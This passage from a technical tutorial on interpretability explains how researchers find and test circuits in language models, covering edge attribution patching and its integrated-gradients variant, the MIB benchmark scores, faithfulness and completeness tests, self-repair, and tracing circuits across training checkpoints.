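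The main obstacle is the amount of compute the search needs. ACDC runs at least one forward pass per edge on every prompt, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are heads and MLPs. The published algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) overstates this growth by calling it exponential. Even with quadratic growth, ACDC is too slow for large models or for repeating the search at many checkpoints.

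### Estimating every edge at once

Syed and colleagues replaced the separate tests with an estimate from calculus. Their method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), extends an approximation that Neel Nanda had proposed for single activations. Write $z_u$ for component $u$'s output on the clean prompt $s$, and $z'_u$ for its output on the corrupted prompt. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

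$$\Delta \mathrm{LD}_{u \to v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v \mathrm{LD}(s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_v \mathrm{LD}(s)$ is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the input to $v$ changes. Multiplying it by the change in $u$'s output predicts the total change in the logit difference, provided the rate stays constant throughout. A backward pass, which training also uses to adjust parameters, computes the gradients for every component at once, so the method scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass.

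The rate usually doesn't stay constant. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real patching and found a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP overstated effects by about a factor of two. Yet it recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, because a search only needs to rank the important edges above the others, and it can do this with poor estimates of their effects. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that survive. This combination beat EAP alone on the documentation task.

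Plain gradients fail completely when the score is flat at the clean prompt. Suppose a score equals one activation up to a ceiling of 1, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the activation lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP's estimate is $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$. KL divergence causes this failure on every edge because it is at its minimum of zero when the model is intact, and its gradient there is also zero.

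Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repair this by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts. Their method is EAP with *integrated gradients*, or EAP-IG. Let $s$ and $s'$ now stand for the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. With $m$ steps, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v \mathrm{LD}\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

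In the invented example, five steps put the activation at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. The true effect is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer to it.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes the search about five times as expensive as EAP:

| Method | How it scores an edge | Approximate cost in GPT-2 small, per prompt pair |
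|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | Corrupts it in the full model | 32,500 forward passes |
| ACDC | Corrupts it in the partly pruned model | 32,500 forward passes |
| EAP | Gradient at the clean prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, five steps | Average gradient between the prompts | 5 forward, 5 backward |

For a model with this many edges, exact patching at all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take about 5 million forward passes per prompt pair. EAP-IG would take about 770 forward and 770 backward passes.

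EAP-IG found circuits that preserved at least as much of the model's behaviour as EAP's did on all six tasks Hanna and colleagues tried in GPT-2 small. Its advantage was that it identified more of the few dozen most important edges, though it didn't consistently estimate the size of real patching effects more accurately. A simpler method, which averages the gradients at just the clean and corrupted prompts, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from real patching scores soon kept more than 80% of the model's score, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%.

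### From scores to a circuit

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge. The researcher can then keep every edge whose score exceeds a threshold, or keep the $n$ highest-scoring edges. Either rule can keep an edge into a head without keeping any edge out of it. That head can't affect the output, so the researcher has to prune it afterwards.

Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search to ensure that every selected edge has a route to the output. The circuit starts with only the logits. At each step, the search considers the edges that lead into components already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score, along with the component it comes from. Using absolute scores keeps components that hurt task performance in the circuit. Selected edges may still lack a route from the input.

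To choose the circuit's size, Hanna and colleagues built circuits of between 30 and 1,000 edges, going up to 2,000 if none of those worked. They wanted a circuit with 1–2% of the model's edges that preserved at least 85% of its performance, a property known as faithfulness. Testing these circuits can take longer than scoring the edges.

A circuit can fail because one edge is missing. On subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", EAP gave a low score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP. Many of the heads it selected therefore had no input, and pruning removed every edge from its circuits of 100 and 200 edges. On IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the manual circuit's components preserved none of the model's performance. Recovering the components of a known circuit, which is how Syed and colleagues judged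 EAP, is therefore weak evidence that a search has worked.

### Which methods do best

*MIB*, the benchmark that also tested learned constants, compares search methods without relying on manual circuits. It builds circuits of ten sizes from each method's scores, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measures the share $f$ of the full model's score that each circuit keeps. Its circuit-model distance is the average gap between $f$ and 1:

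$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, and lower is better. A companion measure takes the area under $f$ itself, which favours methods that select only helpful components. These are some of the distances:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
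| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching on whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The "inputs" version of EAP-IG is from Hanna and colleagues. The "activations" version interpolates between component outputs one layer at a time, so the compute it needs also grows with the model's depth. The learned-mask method trains a weight for every edge, with a penalty for keeping too many. Dashes mark combinations that needed too much compute to run.

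EAP-IG on inputs had the best average in *MIB*, but other methods were close and the ranking varied by task. Plain EAP did best on the difficult science questions. Methods that choose whole components did much worse, probably because including a component also includes all its outgoing edges, useful or not.

Exact patching had the lowest distance on IOI in GPT-2 small but did badly elsewhere, even though EAP only approximates it. The benchmark used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. Exact patching also scores each edge separately, and these scores may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together.

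The integral used to compute the distances gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so circuits with less than 5% of the edges get only a twentieth of the weight. A method could therefore score well overall and still do poorly at the small sizes researchers usually study.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were particularly effective in a competition that used the benchmark. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which would account for how the gradient itself changes.

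### Circuits made of features

A head or an MLP can do several unrelated jobs, so some researchers search for circuits among smaller units. They train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express a component's activations as a combination of many learned *features*, only a few of which are active at once. A feature may respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced *sparse feature circuits*, whose nodes are these features. According to Hanna and colleagues, the method splits the embeddings, each layer's attention block, each MLP and the residual stream into thousands of features, and connects features only to those in the next layer. *Attribution graphs*, from researchers at Anthropic, show how features influence one another on a single prompt, using a replacement model in which learned features replace the MLPs.

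Smaller units are not always better. In separate tests, *MIB* measured how well different units isolate a specified variable, such as which answer a model has chosen. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. On easy science questions in Gemma-2 2B, interventions on the ordinary dimensions had the predicted result 82% of the time on average across layers, compared with 70% for the features.

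Features also make it harder to compare circuits across training. A feature depends on the activations used to train the autoencoder, whereas an attention head has a fixed place in the architecture. Features learned at the final checkpoint may describe an early checkpoint poorly. If researchers train a separate set of features at each checkpoint, they must match the sets before they can tell whether a feature has persisted.

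### What to record

Since each choice in the search can change the circuit, a published circuit should come with a record of five of them:

- **Unit.** State whether the nodes are heads, heads at particular positions, MLPs or features, and whether the search selects nodes or edges. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit correspond to 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so "size" means little without the unit.
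- **Prompts.** Give the clean prompts, the corrupted ones and how they pair up. *MIB* points out that if the corrupted IOI prompt contains a random new name, the task becomes choosing the correct name over that random one.
- **Replacement value.** Name it for both the search and the later test. In *MIB*, circuits found by patching from matched prompts beat those found with means, but the benchmark also used matched prompts for its test. Conmy and colleagues saw the choice decide the outcome in two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms: ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros and did poorly with corrupted activations.
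- **Metric.** Give the measure and say whether the search ranked edges by signed or absolute effect.
- **Size.** Report the number of edges, the rule that selected them and the results at other sizes.

A study that compares checkpoints has to keep these settings the same, or a difference between two circuits could come from the search instead of from training. Even a fixed threshold can cause this problem. If the model's logit difference and every edge's effect double between two checkpoints, more edges will pass the same threshold although their relative importance hasn't changed.

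## Testing the circuit that was found

A circuit search returns a subgraph whether or not the model has a compact mechanism for the task. EAP-IG ranks every edge, so there are always some at the top. Researchers have to test the subgraph in separate experiments before they can claim that it carries out the behaviour. The experiments described here all use a single checkpoint.

### Four properties to test

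For a set $X$ of model parts, $m(X)$ is the mean task score when the experimenter ablates every part outside $X$. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the empty set, so $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated.

*Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's score that the circuit keeps on its own:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

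A value of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the full model, and 0 means that it scores the same as the fully ablated model. We subtract $m(\varnothing)$ because the fully ablated model can still have a nonzero score. If the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated one scores 1, a circuit that also scores 1 has recovered nothing, but without the subtraction its value would be 25%. The ratio can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and it becomes unstable at checkpoints where the model can barely do the task, because the denominator is then close to zero.

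*Necessity* is the share of the score that the model loses when the experimenter ablates the circuit and leaves the rest intact:

$$\text{necessity}(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit can be faithful without being necessary if the rest of the model can also do the task. Even a necessary component can explain little of the behaviour. For example, ablating the first MLP often ruins a behaviour because every later layer depends on its output, but that MLP could not perform the task alone.

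Wang and colleagues proposed two stricter criteria in their work on IOI. A circuit is *complete* if it breaks in the same way as the model. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the full model should leave similar scores, so this gap should be small:

$$\big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

A circuit is *minimal* if it has no superfluous parts. For each component $c$ in the circuit, there should be some subset $K$ of the other components such that removing $c$ after removing $K$ substantially changes the circuit's score.

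Here is an invented model in which head D finds the repeated name, head A copies the other name, and head B copies it only when A has failed:

| Parts working normally | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 4.0 |
| Whole model except A | 3.7 |
| Whole model except D and A | 1.3 |
| Only D, A and B | 3.4 |
| Only D and A | 3.4 |
| Only D and B | 3.1 |
| Only D | 1.0 |
| None | 1.0 |

Suppose a search returns D and A. Their faithfulness is $(3.4 - 1.0)/(4.0 - 1.0) = 0.80$, and their necessity is $(4.0 - 1.3)/3.0 = 0.90$. Both values are high, but the circuit is incomplete. Removing A from the circuit leaves a score of 1.0, while removing A from the whole model leaves 3.7 because B compensates. Adding B to the circuit reduces the gap between the two scores from 2.7 to 0.6.

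The example also shows why the definition of minimality includes the subset $K$. Removing B lowers the score from 3.1 to 1.0 if A has already been removed, but changes nothing if the three-head circuit is intact. Without $K$, B would therefore look superfluous.

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's mean logit difference, a plain ratio with no baseline subtracted. Testing completeness is harder because a realistic circuit has too many subsets to check them all. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search for the largest gap between the circuit and the model. The greedy search found subsets whose removal affected the two very differently, so even this carefully studied circuit leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

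### Faithfulness and necessity in four models

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, applied the first two tests to a task with no single correct answer. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing or a natural force. The score is therefore the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of more than 400 inanimate nouns. They ran EAP-IG on 500 prompt pairs in each of four models and tested the circuits on at least 3,800 other pairs. They put the circuit's activations from the first kind of sentence into a run on the second kind, so the unpatched run on the second sentence served as the baseline $m(\varnothing)$.

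The smallest circuits with at least 85% faithfulness contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Random sets of equally many edges recovered almost none of the score.

A much smaller set of edges was necessary. When Punzo and colleagues ablated only the 20 highest-ranked edges, between 1.4% and 5.6% of the score remained, depending on the model. They then ablated other groups of 20 edges, drawn from ranks 21 to 200, to see whether removing any group of high-ranked edges would lower the score as much. The most damaging of these groups left 58% of the score in Qwen and about 70% or more in the other models.

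This is good evidence that the top 20 edges matter more than those ranked near them, but not that they compute animacy. One of the highest-scoring edges connects the input to the first MLP, which contributed little directly to the final preference. The researchers infer that this MLP prepares or passes on information about the verb. Cutting such an early connection could disable many behaviours. The replacement activations also came from sentences that call for an inanimate noun, so the false information they carried may have caused part of the damage.

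The circuits also cover only the pairs that the models got right. A pair counted as correct only if the score was positive for the first sentence and negative for the second, which was true of 45% to 50% of pairs. The researchers discarded the rest before the search.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Single ablations are least reliable when a model has more than one way to do something. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers compensated for nearly all of the effect of removing the name movers, so a researcher who looked only at that result would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

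McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, which makes it harder to explain. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it would be an obvious cause of backup layers.

Some self-repair occurs without a backup component. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so removing one output can enlarge the effect of the others. Suppose a head contributes 10 to the logit difference before normalisation, the other components contribute 30, and the divisor is 10. The logit difference is then 4, of which the head supplies 1. If removing the head reduces the divisor to 9, the other components contribute $30/9 \approx 3.33$. The logit difference therefore falls by 0.67 instead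 of 1, even though the other components' outputs have not changed.

A head that lowers a logit can have a similar effect. If it does so only when an earlier head has raised that logit, ablating the earlier head also stops the later head from lowering it.

In each of these cases, the effect of ablating a single component understates what it does in the intact model. The remedy is to ablate several components together. Ji and colleagues did this with the eight first-layer heads of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the bracket task. At step 32,000, the intact model scored 3.55. Zeroing all eight heads together lowered the score by 2.80, whereas the effects of zeroing them one at a time summed to 0.078.

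| Training step | Drop when all eight heads are zeroed together | Sum of the eight single drops | Sum of the single effects, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Helpful and harmful heads cancelling in the sum does not explain why the single effects add up to less than the joint effect. The last column removes the signs, and the single effects at step 32,000 still add up to only a sixth of the joint effect.

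The choice of experiment reverses the apparent trend. Between step 32,000 and step 143,000, the heads became far more important as measured by single ablations, but their importance fell by 44% as measured by joint ablation. The intact model's score was almost the same at both steps.

These eight heads are in the same layer and read the same input, so none of them can respond to the loss of another the way backup name movers do. Either later components compensate, or the heads together supply more than the later layers need, so losing one-eighth does little harm.

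These heads may contribute mostly a fixed output, since replacing their outputs with position-wise means did little damage on synthetic strings at the final checkpoint. If the same was true at step 32,000, the joint effect came mostly from removing a constant that later layers relied on, rather than from losing information about the brackets.

#### Searching for a substitute

Researchers can also look for a backup directly. Punzo and colleagues removed the whole animacy circuit from each model's graph and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. The best substitute recovered 0.04% of the score in GPT-2 small and less in the other three models. When they removed only the top 20 edges and repeated the search, the best substitute recovered 5.6% of the score, in Gemma.

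They take this as evidence that the circuit is necessary, but concede that it doesn't rule out every kind of backup. A backup might be spread over a very large number of edges, or might appear only with different prompts or a different search objective.

If the removed edges include the only routes by which information about the verb enters the later layers, no substitute can work, however much redundancy those layers contain. In GPT-2 small, the removed circuit had 3,188 edges, roughly a tenth of the graph. A more sensitive search would remove one stage of the circuit at a time, such as the late MLPs that favour one group of nouns, and leave the early stages in place. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers this way, by removing the heads that copy the name but keeping the ones that determine where those heads attend.

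### Whether the circuit is specific to the task

A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, because the model may use the same components for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for specificity by ablating the circuit for one task and measuring performance on another. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. The researchers used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

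For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every head and MLP with EAP-IG and selected the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then set the outputs of these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

The first comparison was with random sets of equal size. Removing many components will damage a model whichever ones they are, so the study defines necessity as the extra damage from removing the circuit:

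$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If an intact model gets every question right, and its accuracy falls to 80% when a random set is removed and to 24% when the circuit is removed, this measure is 0.56. The average across the models and tasks was also 0.56. Boolean logic was the main exception, with a value close to zero.

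The average probably overstates how necessary the circuits are. According to the paper's counts, some of the random sets could not have had the same mix of heads and MLPs as the circuits, although the researchers describe them that way. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLPs, so none remained for the random set. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24 components, almost all of them MLPs, which leaves only a few of the model's 26 MLPs for the random set. Part of the measured necessity must therefore come from the difference between removing MLPs and removing heads.

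The comparison between tasks doesn't depend on random sets, and its result was much less favourable. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a circuit found for another task. Replacing the outputs with means instead of zeros increased this gap to only 1.6 points.

Circuits for two different tasks shared most of their components. Their average Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 0.56. Two random selections of 10% of a model's components would have an index of about 0.05.

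They also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components found in only one circuit, this time counting only components selected for every prompt. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so at least one circuit contained something specific to its task.

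#### Smaller units and shared machinery

The researchers repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons as the units. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons, so the neuron circuits were specific to a task, unlike the component circuits. But the neuron circuits were not consistent across prompts. At the median, a task's circuit included 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the neurons. The study also tracked the reuse of components through OLMo-2 pretraining and found that it declined after the first 32 billion tokens.

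*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that a circuit need not be specific to one task, because training may favour general-purpose operations that a model can reuse, and this reuse may help it generalise. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLPs. The other three were attention heads. One attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, while the other two attended to relevant tokens in several tasks, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI.

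According to the paper, Merullo and colleagues had earlier found that a coloured-objects task in GPT-2 medium used 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit, which they took as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. The new results weaken that inference, because components are also shared between addition and science questions, which nobody would expect to use the same algorithm. To support the claim that two tasks share an algorithm, researchers would need to show that the common heads do the same job in both tasks and that circuits for unrelated tasks overlap less.

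Defenders of circuits also reply that the study treats a circuit as a list of components, whereas a full circuit includes the connections between them. Two tasks can depend on different parts of the same MLP's output through different edges, so zeroing the MLP would damage both tasks even though their circuits differ. Removing almost every MLP is also a crude intervention that few behaviours could survive. The results are strong evidence against treating a list of important heads and MLPs as the mechanism of one task, but weaker evidence against circuits that specify edges.

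### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

More than one circuit may pass these tests. A different search method can produce a different circuit, and the same circuit can score differently under another ablation method.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same kind of activation difference by a modified gradient. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more than that. The two methods' circuits also differed in how much they mattered, with an average necessity of 0.56 for EAP-IG and 0.11 for RelP.

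The direction of patching may explain some of the disagreement. The study computed EAP-IG scores along the path between the clean and corrupted prompts, but took RelP's gradients at the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to restoring activations one at a time. Restoring and corrupting can pick out different components, so each circuit could accurately capture a different aspect of the same computation.

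Punzo and colleagues ran their search with three random seeds, using a different set of 500 prompt pairs each time, and the resulting circuits had overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. This shows that the result doesn't depend on which prompts they drew, but another search method could still find a different circuit.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) concluded in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* that a faithfulness score reflects the experimenter's method as well as the circuit. They tested published circuits with different forms of ablation and found that apparently minor changes, such as using a different replacement value or ablating edges instead of components, had large effects on the scores.

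On the IOI task, the same subgraph could do well under mean ablation and badly under zero ablation, and neither result would be wrong. Means taken over IOI prompts preserve the signal that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to produce that signal.

One answer to Miller and colleagues is therefore to make the ablation part of the claim. "These heads decide which of the two names GPT-2 small prefers, given that a name is coming" is more precise than "these heads perform IOI", and it makes clear which test is appropriate. Not every finding is so sensitive to the choice of ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks.

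A circuit can have high faithfulness and still perform worse than the full model. When Punzo and colleagues replaced the common nouns in the score with the names of people and things and searched again, the new circuit in Llama 3.2 3B had a faithfulness of 1.54. The difference it produced between the two kinds of sentence was about one and a half times the full model's, but it gave the right preference on only 95% of the pairs, all of which the full model got right.

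Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria could identify a single explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could examine every candidate circuit. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. A language model has far too many subgraphs to check exhaustively, so finding one faithful circuit doesn't show that it is the only one.

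Whether this is a serious problem depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and allows researchers to control it. Any circuit that lets a researcher correct a wrong answer, for example, may be good enough for that purpose. Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for a researcher studying how a behaviour developed, because two circuits that explain the final checkpoint equally well may contain different heads, and those heads may have formed at different times.

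### Controls for a circuit claim

The circuit should be tested on prompts that were not used to find it, and these should differ from the search prompts by more than random sampling. In the animacy study, Punzo and colleagues built all 20,000 original pairs from ten groups of nouns and verbs, so the same words could appear in both the search and the test. They also tried a harder version with sentences from another dataset and named people and things as the answers. The full models still answered 84% to 94% of these prompts correctly, but the circuits scored 5% in GPT-2 small, 17% in Llama, 47% in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. Testing only on held-out prompts of the original form would not have revealed this gap.

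Random sets of edges can be weak controls because most of them don't connect the input to the output, so a circuit can easily beat them. The groups that Punzo and colleagues took from ranks 21 to 200 are a fairer comparison because those edges also scored well. The number of controls also limits how strong the evidence can be. If ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating any of 100 random sets, the chance of that result for another random set would be 1 in 101, or about 1%. With five random sets, it would be 1 in 6.

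Ji and colleagues combined several of these controls when they tested their account of bracket matching. On one group of strings, they identified 24 directions in the residual stream that encode which brackets are open. When they removed those directions from the outputs of the components thought to write them, accuracy on 384 other strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This kind of test supports a claim about what the components compute, whereas zeroing the components would show only that their output matters.

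The same intervention had a smaller effect on brackets in natural contexts, where accuracy fell from 83.6% to 58.2%. The model still used those directions there, but it evidently used other information too.

Researchers should jointly ablate components that seem to do the same job, as well as the circuit as a whole. Testing every group is impossible, and a model with 144 components has 10,296 pairs alone. Researchers can narrow the choice by looking for heads that attend to the same token or write similar outputs, and for components whose contribution grows after another component is ablated. They should report the joint effect beside the sum of the single effects, because the difference reveals redundancy.

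Each score should have a confidence interval. With 200 test prompts and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about 7 percentage points either side, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two circuits on one task may be chance. Scoring both circuits on the same prompts and calculating the interval for the difference will usually narrow it. The standard method is to resample the prompts with replacement many times and recalculate the difference each time. If many prompts share a template, the researcher should resample whole templates, because a thousand prompts made from 15 templates provide much less independent evidence than a thousand unrelated prompts.

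## Following a circuit through training

Researchers who study a circuit over time have to decide which checkpoint to use for choosing its components and which other checkpoints to measure them at. Naomi Saphra has made the best-known argument against examining only the final checkpoint.

### Saphra's argument

Saphra set out her case in 2023 in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, whose title is her name for methods that look only at a model's final state. Her argument has three premises:

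1. People invent causes for traits whose development they haven't seen. Europeans long believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a willing host. Researchers who find a tidy pattern in a trained network, such as a neuron that responds to one property, can likewise assume too quickly that the model relies on it.
2. Experiments on the finished model don't always expose the mistake. An intervention may affect only one kind of behaviour, miss interactions between features, or push the model into unfamiliar states that produce misleading patterns of their own.
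3. Training can leave structures behind that don't explain the present behaviour. A structure may have lost its original function, or may be a side effect. This is plausible because language models change so much. Early on, they behave much like n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it.

She concludes that without the training history it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis, and advises researchers to repeat their analysis at several intermediate checkpoints.

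Her own example comes from text classifiers that her co-authors fine-tuned many times with different random seeds. The finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that each run had become trapped in one region of the loss surface, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Checkpoints helped separate the two explanations. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it during training, which supported trapping, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

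One reply is that a model's output at step 143,000 depends only on the prompt and the parameters at that step. If the question is how that model works, its circuit is the right thing to study, and no fact about step 2,000 can make the circuit more or less faithful. Saphra partly agrees, accepting that researchers can establish simple claims from a finished model, such as that a neuron activates when a certain property is present.

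The second premise also mainly supports doing better experiments on the finished model, such as joint ablations and harder prompts. Earlier checkpoints can suggest what to test, but they can't replace those tests. The third premise is a stronger objection to claims about origins, such as "the model learned IOI by developing these heads". Saphra adds that causal claims require an intervention, so watching training isn't enough to support them either.

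### Three ways to choose the components

Write $E_t(c)$ for the effect of ablating component $c$ at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ for the final checkpoint.

In *backward tracing*, the researcher chooses components with a large effect at $T$ and measures the same components at earlier checkpoints. In each of three Pythia models, Dahiya and Blondin found the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the correct name at $T$, then measured that same head at earlier checkpoints. This design shows when a component took on its final role, but it can't reveal components that mattered earlier and then stopped mattering.

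*Forward tracing* starts from an early checkpoint instead. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories, some of which stated a secret code that the model later had to repeat. Four first-layer heads stood out because their outputs began to vary much more from prompt to prompt between steps 200 and 1,000. Removing all four cut accuracy from 98% to 40% at step 800, and from 99.5% to 17% at step 10,000, so these heads remained important long after the model learned the task. But forward tracing can't reveal a component that joins the circuit later.

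*Rediscovery* means running the search again at every checkpoint. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M. The model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". At step 2,000, Pythia-1B got both sentences right in 99.0% of pairs, and two heads, L15H7 and L15H2, carried nearly all the information about the subject's number to the end of the prompt. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, and it remained so until the end of training. Tracing L13H7 backward through training would have missed the two early heads, and tracing those two forward would have missed L13H7.

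Rediscovering the circuit at different checkpoints yields a series of circuits, but it doesn't show whether a new set of heads carries out a new procedure. The answer can also depend on the unit studied, such as heads or neurons. At step 18,000, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues needed 21 MLP neurons at the subject's position to account for at least half of the agreement effect, and 18 of those were still in the corresponding set at the final checkpoint. Many neurons had switched from working through L15H7 to working through L13H7. This change would look like a replacement to someone studying only heads and like continuity to someone studying only neurons.

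### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two components matter for IOI. The *copier* raises the logit of the repeated name, "John", and the *suppressor* lowers it. Contributions to the logit difference add up, so ablating a component removes exactly its own contribution.

| Contribution | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
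| Suppressor | 0.0 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Rest of the model | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Logit difference | −0.8 | +0.8 | +3.5 |

A researcher examines the final checkpoint and keeps every component whose ablation changes the logit difference by at least 0.5 in either direction. Only the suppressor meets this threshold. The researcher traces it backward through training, finds effects of 2.5, 1.0 and 0.0, and reports that there is nothing yet at the early checkpoint.

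That is true of the suppressor but not of the model. A model with no mechanism for the task should have a logit difference near zero, but here it is −0.8, which makes "John" about 2.2 times as probable as "Mary". The copier was pushing the model towards the wrong answer, and ablating it would have raised the logit difference to +0.4 and made "Mary" more probable.

Forward tracing with the same threshold selects only the copier, whose effects at the early, middle and final checkpoints are −1.2, −0.9 and −0.1. The fading of this effect accounts for 1.1 of the 4.3 rise in logit difference from the first checkpoint to the last. The suppressor accounts for 2.5 and the rest of the model for 0.7. The researcher would see only a harmful influence fade and might credit the whole recovery to that. Rediscovery would find the copier at the early checkpoint, both components at the middle one and the suppressor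 at the final one.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would keep the copier in the final circuit, but only because its effect hadn't quite disappeared. In a real model, a threshold that low would also bring in many components unrelated to the early behaviour.

### Moving parts between checkpoints

Tracing measures each component inside its own checkpoint. Dahiya and Blondin define two experiments that carry something from one checkpoint into another:

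- In an *activation graft*, the researcher runs both checkpoints on the same prompt and replaces an activation in one with the corresponding activation from the other.
- In a *parameter transplant*, the researcher copies a head's query, key, value and output matrices from one checkpoint into the same head at another. The receiving model then computes all its own activations.

A graft copies an activation from a late checkpoint, so it includes everything the late model's earlier layers contributed to that activation. A transplant copies the late parameters, which then run on the early model's inputs. If a graft improves the early model and a transplant doesn't, the early model's other layers probably don't produce the inputs the head needs.

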